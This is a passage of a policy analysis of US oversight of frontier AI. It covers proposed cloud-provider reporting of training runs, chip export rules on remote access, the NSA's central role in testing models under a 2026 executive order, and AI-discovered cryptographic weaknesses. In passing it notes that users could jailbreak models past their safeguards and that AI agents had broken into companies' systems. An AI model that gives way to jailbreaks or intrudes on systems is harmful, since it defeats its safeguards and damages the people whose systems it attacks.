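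BSA pointed out that the rules also covered foreign governments that rent American servers, and proposed exempting the low-risk ones. BSA wanted to keep the rules narrow, but the coverage of governments also shows clearly how the reports could serve foreign intelligence. If the Dutch health ministry trained a large enough model on an American cloud, the provider would have to report the training to the US government, including its dates and the ministry's security arrangements. Dutch officials who learned of the report would find it hard to see it as a safety measure between allies.

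In the first round of comments, in 2021, some companies wanted any new rule to respect the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Others feared that a rule would disrupt talks on data transfers between the United States and other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. It did not say which exemption would allow a provider to send the United States government personal data, such as a telephone number, about a European customer who was not suspected of anything.

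The prediction that customers would leave combines two fears, of being watched and of being cut off. NetChoice thought that many might move to foreign providers "to avoid this U.S. oversight". In 2021 several companies had made a similar forecast because they expected foreign customers to worry that Washington might cut them off. A firewall that kept the reports from intelligence agencies could reassure only customers who fear being watched, and those who fear being cut off would still leave. All these forecasts came from companies and groups that wanted the rules narrowed, so what customers did after the 2013 disclosures about American surveillance is better evidence.

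Leaving would also be harder for the lab in Lyon than for a small web business. The lab needs 20,000 linked chips for half a year, and according to BIS, four large companies dominate the cloud market. But a foreign provider with a big enough cluster could advertise that it sends no reports to the US government.

Feldgoise and Dohmen, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, advised BIS to begin with the identity checks and delay the training reports until allied governments agreed to adopt matching rules. CSET (2024), the full version of their comment, adds that BIS would need "a convincing objective" to win support. If every ally had such rules, a lab could no longer avoid reporting by changing providers. But allies would be unlikely to adopt them if they believed the main purpose was to let Washington monitor their companies.

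### What was left of the proposal by late 2026

BIS appears never to have issued a final version. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he also revoked its instruction to collect training reports. His own 2021 order was separate. U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-13*, a presidential message to the Congress that first met that month, treats it as part of the continuing emergency over cyber attacks. BIS could therefore probably finalize the identity checks without new authority, but it would need a new instruction from the president to require the training reports.

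Customer checks meanwhile returned through export licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, made know-your-customer checks against unauthorised remote users a condition of a licence to export certain advanced chips. The bureau now wanted to keep computing power away from customers who could not lawfully buy the chips, rather than to trace hackers or notice dangerous models.

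### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could usually rent them until a new rule considerably narrowed that freedom on 19 November 2026. BIS had concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

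According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, such as a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, in one data centre or in several linked into a single system.

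Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

That is a small cluster by the standards of leading labs. If each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, 760 of them would take more than ten years to do 10^26 operations and just over one year to do 10^25. A company can therefore exceed the limit and still be far from a training run that the 2023 order would have covered. The rule also applies to any use of the chips except commercial recommender systems, which suggest videos or products to users. An operator that wants to use this exception will presumably have to find out what its customer is running,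 which is more than the 2024 proposal required.

Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The rule does not cover allied labs, such as a French-owned lab in Lyon, so they have not been subject to the kind of report that BIS proposed in 2024.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, includes the unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. This shows that BIS, which would have held the 2024 reports, does not always control its own rules. A promise by BIS to use reports only for safety would offer little assurance if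 the White House could instruct it to do something else. However, neither the Treasury nor the Council is a spy agency, and the statement does not show that anyone outside BIS will read the licence applications.

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The ministry was objecting to unilateral controls on computing power, so its warning is evidence that export controls provoke rivals. It does not show how China would respond to a reporting scheme without a ban.

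### Whether a provider would report candidly

A provider can lose a customer by reporting on it. Critics of combining reports with export controls can argue that the combination gives providers a reason to say as little as possible. The usual reply is that the penalties for not reporting are worse than losing the customer. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 draft, a provider that failed to report would have risked a fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater, and up to 20 years in prison if the violation was wilful.

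The contract with the lab in Lyon shows how strong this motive could be. If the provider charges $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips for 174 days bring in about $167 million, and the maximum fine is $334 million. Suppose the provider keeps 40% of its revenue as profit, or $67 million, and sees a 5% chance that a report will lead to a ban. Filing the report then costs it $3.3 million on average. Hiding the deal costs as much if BIS has only a 1% chance of finding out and imposing the full fine. A contract of this size leaves invoices, power bills and hundreds of witnesses, so the provider should report.

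If a ban is certain, however, reporting costs the provider the whole $67 million. With a fine on the same scale, the chance of discovery then has to reach 20% before reporting makes financial sense. The chance may well be that high for a large American company with auditors and shareholders. A small data centre in Southeast Asia that serves a Chinese customer through a shell company might think it is less likely to be caught.

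Licences give the government more leverage over such an operator. If it depends on American chips for its next expansion, "future export restrictions" threaten its business with all its customers, not just the Chinese ones. An operator with 50,000 chips would be foolish to risk its supply for a customer who rents 2,000. A provider that wants to keep such a customer lawfully must apply for a licence, and so tell BIS about the customer. Under the 2024 proposal, by contrast, a provider's only gain from reporting was avoiding punishment.

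Penalties and licences have less influence over how much a provider chooses to learn about its customers. The duty in both rules depends on "knowledge". A salesman who suspects that a Malaysian start-up has a Chinese parent can ask for its ownership records or accept the first answer he gets. The 2024 draft counts wilful blindness as knowledge, but a prosecutor would have to show that the company deliberately avoided the facts. Companies can also lawfully stay under the threshold. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would add them together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, and it will lead some operators to arrange their business so that they have less to disclose.

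Fines can also produce too many reports. The 2024 draft would have penalized a provider for failing to report a deal that "could result" in a covered model, but not for reporting a harmless one. A cautious lawyer would therefore have reported every large foreign customer. If two people each spent ten hours reading each notification, even 500 notifications would have taken 10,000 hours, or about five people working full time for a year.

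These incentives make reports most reliable for the customers that matter least to American security. BIS is unlikely to ban the lab in Lyon, so the provider has little reason to conceal it, and Washington would receive an accurate account of an ally's model. A Chinese lab has a motive to disguise itself, and its provider has a motive not to ask questions.

A ban also limits intelligence gathering. While a Chinese lab trains on an American cloud, the government can observe it through the provider's records. If BIS refuses a licence, the lab has to use Chinese chips or a data centre outside American control, where no American company can report on it to safety officials or intelligence analysts. The government may reasonably decide that slowing the lab down matters more than watching it.

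## The National Security Agency's part in testing frontier models

Under the 2023 and 2024 rules, a civilian bureau was to receive the reports, and labs could not know whether intelligence agencies would read them. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), a central part in testing AI models. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes, and defends the networks that carry American military secrets.

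The order was a response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and held back from general release because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Such models find flaws faster than defenders can repair them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, so Anthropic first shared a preview with about 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence. The order selects models by their hacking ability and doesn't mention training compute, so it can also cover models below the old 10^26 threshold.

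### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Under Section 3, the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the system. They had to consult the Commerce Department, which had run the 2023 programme but was no longer in charge.

Their first task was to build a "classified benchmarking process" for cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A cyber benchmark might require a model to break into a practice network or find the flaws in a program. The order does not describe the tasks. If officials published them, a developer could train its model on them, and any task based on an undisclosed flaw would reveal that flaw. But keeping the tasks secret also prevents a developer from running the test itself before it decides whether to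 approach the government.

The NSA director decides when a model's abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials, but none of them can veto the decision. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its own model was assessed. Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, as saying that developers can decline to join the program but can't decline the designation.

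The order directs CISA to help hospitals, local banks and utilities get covered models for their own defence, where appropriate. It attaches no penalty or duty to the label, but section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged, so the order doesn't stop another department from using the label as a reason to restrict a model.

The second task was to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development will count as covered, give the government access to a covered model, and choose with officials which "trusted partners" will get it early. Asking whether a model will be covered comes closest to a training-run report, because the developer tells officials about a model that outsiders may not know exists.

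The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. If a lab planned to give a model to selected banks and software firms on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks, then arguing for the labs' freedom to release quickly, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether that was the period the parties could agree on. The history of the draft suggests that the period was a compromise.

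Section 3(b)(ii) provides companies some protection in return for access, through "appropriate" requirements concerning confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirement on use matters most for a firewall, because the confidentiality clause behind the 2023 reports did not limit use. A strict limit could let NSA staff attack a model in a test environment but forbid them to use it against a foreign ministry's network or to tell the agency's analysts what the lab can do.

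The order doesn't say which uses are prohibited, and its grammar allows a much narrower reading. "Use" may refer only to the company's intellectual property, in which case the clause would stop officials from copying a lab's methods or giving them to a contractor but would not restrict spying. Even on the broader reading, the protections apply only to access to a covered model, and not to what a lab reveals when it first asks about a model under development or to the scores that the NSA produces. A company also could not use the order to enforce the protections, because section 5(c) states that the order creates no rights against the government. A signed contract might create such rights, but the public cannot see whether any does.

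### From a civilian tester to an unpublished framework

Before the order, the government's main tester was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency in the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the agency their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every leading company. In early May 2026, the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also give the government access to unreleased models.

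CAISI's work went beyond safety. On 1 May it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and in September 2025 it had reported security weaknesses in earlier DeepSeek models. Intelligence analysts also compare foreign labs' abilities with those of American labs, but CAISI published its findings, so DeepSeek could read and dispute them.

Later that month the administration was divided over who should do the testing. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had proposed an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community and that Commerce officials were resisting. The June order gave the decisive judgement to the NSA director but did not create such a centre.

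A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) noted that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responded by writing to two White House officials on 26 June. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised the NSA's expertise and asked that CAISI be allowed to work alongside it and to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing results helps other researchers and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

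Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June as a version of Mythos 5 that was weaker at hacking, biology and AI research. The government then used a much stronger power. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer because, according to RUSI, it would have been difficult to comply any other way. Lutnick reportedly acted after learning that users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Officials also feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use them.

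*Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's AI policies, reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply the models to specified partners and their foreign employees, and that on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable. The restrictions had also interrupted the NSA's work. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. American agencies evidently do not follow a single plan, so a lab that trusts one of them cannot rely on it to restrain another.

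OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while most of Anthropic's customers were still cut off. It had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it began with a few partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned open access, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the administration. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

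The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, so officials had a fresh reason to want tests of hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that the public still lacked, including which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Any limits on use that the agencies wrote under section 3(b)(ii) are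 presumably in the framework, and outsiders cannot check them.

### "All the models"

At a conference in Maryland on 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." Kosiba did not name the companies in talks with the agency or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside a government system or testing the security of classified networks. Each gives the agency a different degree of control. A company can log and cut off use of its own service, but it may know little about what happens to a copy on a classified computer.

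The NSA wants the models partly for its own use. On 5 June Trump signed a separate memorandum, NSPM-11, that told the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally. Current and former officials told the Times that the agency was using it to test the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

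Using a model to study foreign networks is different from using a report to study the lab that made the model. Anthropic had agreed to some arrangement with the NSA, and the Times report did not suggest that the agency was spying on the company. But the same test can serve both safety oversight and intelligence. If a model breaks into seven of ten practice networks, a safety official will want to delay its release until defenders have prepared, while a hacking team will want to use the model. Both need the same score, so a firewall would have to control what people do after reading it.

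### The argument for combining the two uses

In May, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called the NSA the place "where our real computational brains are" and said it would be "insane" to deny it early access to the most capable hacking tools. VandeHei (2026) likewise wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the top models for dangerous behaviour. If that is right, a rule that kept the NSA away from the models would also make the safety tests worse. The people best able to judge whether a model could break into a power company's network are those who know how to do it themselves, and many of them work for the NSA.

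The NSA's skill does not by itself mean it should be in charge, though. It could lend experts to a civilian body, which would decide what they could take back to the agency. Himes himself wanted the Commerce Department to have a role and said the whole government should look at the models' capabilities.

The America First Policy Institute is concerned about "undisclosed models", which a company has trained but which only its own staff can use. The order's access period is tied to a planned release, so a lab that keeps a model to itself may never have to consider it. The institute estimates that in early 2026 such models were about two months ahead of public ones. It gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024 and released four months later. The June export controls had a similar gap. A leaked version of Lutnick's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and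 some reports suggested that Anthropic finished training a successor later that month.

The institute proposes that companies disclose any model that matches or exceeds their best existing one on the classified benchmark, even if it is still in development. The government could read the existing framework as covering these models, or the president could require companies to hand them over for testing. Alternatively, companies could report periodically, for example monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and other offices. The reports could include benchmark scores, the computing power a company devotes to running undisclosed models, and weaknesses in the models and the infrastructure around them.

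With monthly reports, officials would learn about a strong model regardless of its training compute, without waiting for the company to decide on a release. Safety researchers have reason to want this, because a lab can use a powerful internal model to speed up its own research, and an employee can misuse it, long before the public hears of the model. But the institute does not treat safety as a separate purpose. It calls hacking abilities like those of Mythos 5 "must-haves" for the national security agencies and argues that companies cannot be allowed to keep such abilities secret from the government.

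The best reason to use the reports for both safety oversight and foreign intelligence is the risk of theft. A foreign service that steals an undisclosed model may obtain better hacking tools than American defenders have. To prevent this, a counterintelligence officer has to know which models a lab holds and where its security is weak, and a safety official needs much the same information. The NSA has made this argument itself, saying in a statement quoted by Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people".

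But if the NSA, the Treasury and CAISI all receive a monthly list of weaknesses, foreign spies have three more places to find it. The Congressional Research Service warned that even under the existing order, government systems holding sensitive details of models could attract attackers. The institute's evidence about insiders is also weak. It suggests that "perhaps as much as 50%" of researchers at top AI companies are unvetted Chinese nationals. That estimate is too loose to support a rule, and nationality alone does not show that a researcher is a spy. The institute's case for protecting the models holds up without that figure, but the monthly report could leave out infrastructure weaknesses and let the agencies inspect them at the lab.

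### Secrecy, appeals and pressure

American critics mainly object that the president can now control the release of AI models without published rules. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner, who wrote its article and the October list of unanswered questions, imagines a president who makes his own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party's. He has no evidence that this has happened, but he argues that voters would have no way to find out if it did.

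Some commentators on the right agree about the licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order creates an involuntary approval regime and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, but it does not forbid officials to rely on other laws, such as export controls, or to make informal requests. VandeHei reported in December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the NSA's hidden scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or say what legal power officials had used.

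Under the order, a company cannot appeal the NSA's judgement and may not know which test its model passed or failed. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to add disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Some bills would name a civilian custodian for the reports. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a smaller change. Officials could keep the tests classified but publish a screen based on compute or capability, so that developers would know whether they were under review.

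None of these remedies would by itself stop the NSA from using submissions for intelligence. A lab could know the threshold, receive its score and have a right to sue over a delayed release while NSA analysts kept studying everything the lab had submitted. A strict firewall would prevent that but leave the lab without an appeal. Companies that complain about the framework may want either kind of protection, and their complaints about delays are not evidence that they fear spying.

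### How allies responded

Louise Marie Hurel's criticism for RUSI concerns governments and customers outside the United States. She accepts that states have legitimate reasons to examine powerful models, but contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, under which the AI Office can demand information and evaluate general-purpose models using published legal powers. The American government previews models before any ally does and chooses them by a secret threshold. An ally cannot tell whether the NSA is checking a model for dangers to everyone or learning how to use it against that ally's networks.

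Hurel expects the order and the June export controls to strengthen the push for "AI sovereignty", meaning models and computing power under a country's own control. The European Commission had just announced a technological sovereignty package, and a group of British companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK planned to build a sovereign frontier model. Other countries may prefer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, Alibaba's family of Chinese models.

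These projects are weak evidence about intelligence use. The order probably did not cause them, because large industrial plans take longer to prepare than the few weeks between the order and Hurel's article. The shutdown of 12 June also gave allies a more immediate reason for distrust than the NSA's preview did. European customers lost Fable overnight because of an American official's letter, not the NSA's testing. As with the 2024 cloud proposal, a firewall would not remove the fear of being cut off.

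Labs can also be reluctant to cooperate with a body whose powers are public. According to Hurel, they are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. Companies may withhold information from any body that can restrict their products, whether or not it is an intelligence agency.

### What a company's participation can prove

The leading American labs have been talking to the NSA, and some have delayed or limited releases at the government's request. A company may cooperate because refusing would hurt it more, so a supporter of the framework can't take this cooperation as proof that an intelligence agency's involvement does not deter companies.

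Penalties for refusal reduce how much an observer can learn from a lab's participation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all labs worry about the NSA reading their information. If labs can refuse without penalty, perhaps 90% of the unworried labs and 30% of the worried ones would take part. The chance that a participating lab is unworried would then be 75%, up from 50% before it joined. If refusal could bring export controls or the loss of government contracts, perhaps 98% of unworried labs and 95% of worried ones would join. The chance that a participating lab is unworried would then be about 51%, so an observer would learn almost nothing from its participation.

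The pressure on American labs in 2026 was closer to the second case. In February the Pentagon began a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military uses of its models, and it later designated the company a supply-chain risk. Hurel argues that a firm in this position has little leverage to refuse voluntary access. The Center for American Progress assumes that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. This is plausible, since OpenAI limited the launch two weeks after Lutnick's letter, but the Center is inferring OpenAI's motive. The export controls cannot have been a punishment for refusing the August framework, because it did not yet exist.

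Companies also have incentives to join. A trusted relationship with the government can lead to contracts, and participants can help choose which customers get early access. The newsletter hightechir, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, adds that the benchmark is secret, so a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. It also quotes the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, which expected labs to participate "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later".

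Anthropic's behaviour is more informative because the company refused to relax certain limits on military use. It went to court when the Pentagon retaliated. Hurel describes the dispute as one over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Yet Anthropic also agreed to let the NSA use Mythos, so it seems to have objected to particular uses of its models rather than to intelligence agencies in general. This suggests that a believable limit on use could affect what a lab is willing to share, although one company's dispute over military contracts is limited evidence for this.

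The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results. As with the 2023 survey, a count of participants would not show how candidly they answered. A better measure would be how much labs volunteer when nobody can check. A worried lab could join the framework, submit each model shortly before release and not mention the stronger one it uses internally.

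The NSA also learns little about foreign labs from the framework, which adds mostly to its knowledge of American ones. A Chinese developer has no reason to give the agency an unreleased model. The White House told companies in August that the testing programme would not include open-weight models, but the NSA can download those without anyone's cooperation.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

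Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Information about such weaknesses has obvious value to a code-breaking agency. The labs had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

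Anthropic had been more open on 28 July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026). The paper describes two improved attacks found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other works on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication put no one's messages at risk, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that people still rely on.

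Encryption works because the holder of a key can unlock a message quickly, while anyone else faces a calculation too long to finish. A mathematical weakness shortens that calculation. If the best known attack on a cipher takes 2^128 steps, a computer doing 10^18 steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to complete it. If a new method cut the work to 2^80 steps, the same computer would need two weeks. These figures are illustrative, since the labs have not said how large the real improvement is.

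A defender who learns of such a shortcut knows which cipher to replace and how urgently, but a spy can use it to read messages until their owners switch. The spy can also read messages recorded years earlier, which no later upgrade can protect. A vendor can often send out a repair for an ordinary software flaw within days, whereas replacing a cipher means changing every device and program that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years to move their own systems to newer standards but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

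It would be hard to report such a weakness in a cipher without also helping attackers. A lab could name the cipher and withhold the method, but skilled codebreakers would then have a much better chance of finding the method themselves. The NSA has to protect American secrets and read foreign ones, and knowing the method would help it do both.

No public evidence shows that the NSA used the findings for spying. On 2 December it joined two other federal bodies in announcing that American companies "have disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography in current use. In a separate notice, the NSA urged a faster move to newer encryption. An agency that wanted to exploit the weaknesses for as long as possible would have had reason to keep quiet, because foreign governments can read the warning and change their systems too. The labs confirmed in their statement that the newer standards, which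 rest on different mathematics, do not share the weaknesses.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) recounts that the joint notice found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA's own notice described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both could be true, because most people's messages lose their value quickly, but a military plan or an informant's name may have to stay secret for decades.

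For some time before 2 December, only the labs and the officials they had told knew of the discoveries. According to VandeHei, at least three companies began privately telling the NSA and CAISI in the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI-driven research on cryptography at the NSA's request. One source said that Anthropic's pause began in October. The NSA therefore probably knew of the progress at least a month before the public did, though it may not have known of the specific weaknesses. Even if it cared only about defence, it would have needed time to check the findings and prepare a warning, so the delay does not show which use it had in mind.

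The same sources said that the NSA was considering a rule giving it a first look at any significant code-breaking result found with AI, as well as security clearances for people who do sensitive work in this field. Altman thought the government was right to decide "who sees what when" because its interest in encryption is so strong. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing down technology, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It said its work with the companies combined protection against spies with research "that improves national security".

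Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings before any such rule existed, even though the findings were of obvious interest to an intelligence agency. A rule could change that for researchers. American AI companies employ experts from many countries, and one of the Reuters sources said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. A researcher in London who expects this has a reason to choose another subject, or to finish the work somewhere that does not report to the NSA.

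## What foreign customers did after the 2013 surveillance disclosures

In June 2013 the Washington Post and the Guardian began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied from the agency. The documents showed that the NSA was collecting far more internet traffic than the government had admitted and was working directly with leading internet companies to spy on certain people, according to the Benton Institute's *Snowden’s disclosures about NSA spying had a scary effect on free speech*. Under a programme called PRISM, the agency obtained emails, files and other data from nine companies, including Microsoft and Google. The companies denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers but acknowledged obeying legal orders.

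In 2013, foreign customers learned within a few weeks that an American agency could make an American provider hand over their data. No foreign lab has had to react to mandatory training-run reports, because BIS never finalised its 2024 proposal to require them. The response of cloud customers after 2013 is therefore the closest available test of whether intelligence access drives customers away.

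### Forecasts and market shares

In August 2013, *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?* (Castro, 2013), a report from the think tank ITIF, estimated that American cloud companies could lose between $22 billion and $35 billion in revenue by 2016. Castro assumed that they would eventually lose about 10% of the foreign market to European and Asian competitors for the lower figure, and 20% for the higher. He drew on a survey taken just after the disclosures, in which 10% of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider and another 56% said they were less likely to use one.

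*The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, from the market research firm Forrester, said the loss could be as high as $180 billion, a quarter of IT service providers' revenue, but only if customers cared more about government spying than about the business benefits of the cloud. In June 2015 ITIF said the losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion, though Fortune (2015) noted that ITIF gave no new total.

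Market shares since then suggest that foreign customers did not abandon American cloud providers. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) reports that European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has barely changed since. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now hold 70%. European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. At a 29% share, they would have earned about €17.7 billion in 2024 instead of roughly €9.2 billion.

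Synergy's estimates vary between editions, but all show a large fall in the European share. TechRadar's *European cloud market is being dominated by three big players* cites an estimate of 13%, down from 27% in 2017.

These figures begin four years after the disclosures, so they would not show whether customers left in 2013 and returned by 2017. Market shares also don't measure how much the American companies would have sold without the disclosures. The companies might have lost $35 billion in sales and still have grown faster than their competitors. The figures do count against Castro's assumption that customers would move to foreign competitors and stay there, at least in Europe after 2017.

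Some customers with unusually sensitive data did leave. In June 2014 the German government cited the disclosures when it announced that it would end a contract with Verizon, an American telecoms company that ran part of the government's network. Losing one such contract hardly affects market shares, but access to a government network is far more useful to a foreign intelligence service than access to a shop's website.

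### Fewer sensitive searches on the same search engine

Researchers found clearer signs of change in what people did online than in which companies they used. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) used Google data on how often people in eleven countries searched for 282 terms before and after June 2013. Raters had scored each term's sensitivity, for example by how likely it seemed to get a user into trouble with the American government. Marthews and Tucker compared the change in searches for sensitive terms with the change for harmless ones.

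After the disclosures, people searched less for terms that might attract the government's attention. Tucker's own account, Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, gives "anthrax" as an example. In America's ten largest trading partners, people also searched less for personally embarrassing terms such as "eating disorder". The effect was small, with earlier studies of Google traffic finding a 5% fall in sensitive searches, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*. The same article reports that Penney, a legal scholar, found a larger effect on Wikipedia, where views of articles related to terrorism fell by roughly 20 to 30% after June 2013.

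The Google study had no comparison group of users who hadn't heard the news, because everyone heard it at about the same time. StatsChat (2014), a blog by statisticians in New Zealand, reported that searches in other categories fell by a similar amount, which makes it harder to attribute the drop to fear of the government. It also reported the change in the United States but not in other countries, contrary to Tucker's account. The evidence for an effect is therefore weaker for foreigners than for Americans.

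Even a firm result would not show that people changed search engines, because someone can easily stop searching for "anthrax" and still use Google for everything else. Tucker said the data could not show whether foreign users had moved to a non-American search engine.

Companies can make a similar choice about their data. Suppose a German manufacturer spends €10 million a year on an American cloud, and 3% of that goes on files that a spy might want. Moving everything to a European provider that charges 20% more would cost an extra €2 million a year, plus a one-time €5 million to rewrite the company's software. If the rewriting cost falls in proportion, moving only the sensitive files would cost €150,000 once and an extra €60,000 a year. This would protect the files the manufacturer cares about and leave the American provider with 97% of the contract.

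If every foreign customer did this, the American providers' foreign sales would be only 3% lower, which would be very hard to notice in a market that grew sixfold. But an intelligence service would have lost the files it most wanted. Stable market shares are good evidence that surveillance did not ruin the American cloud industry, but customers could have stopped trusting it with their secrets without changing those shares much.

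### Whom Section 702 can target

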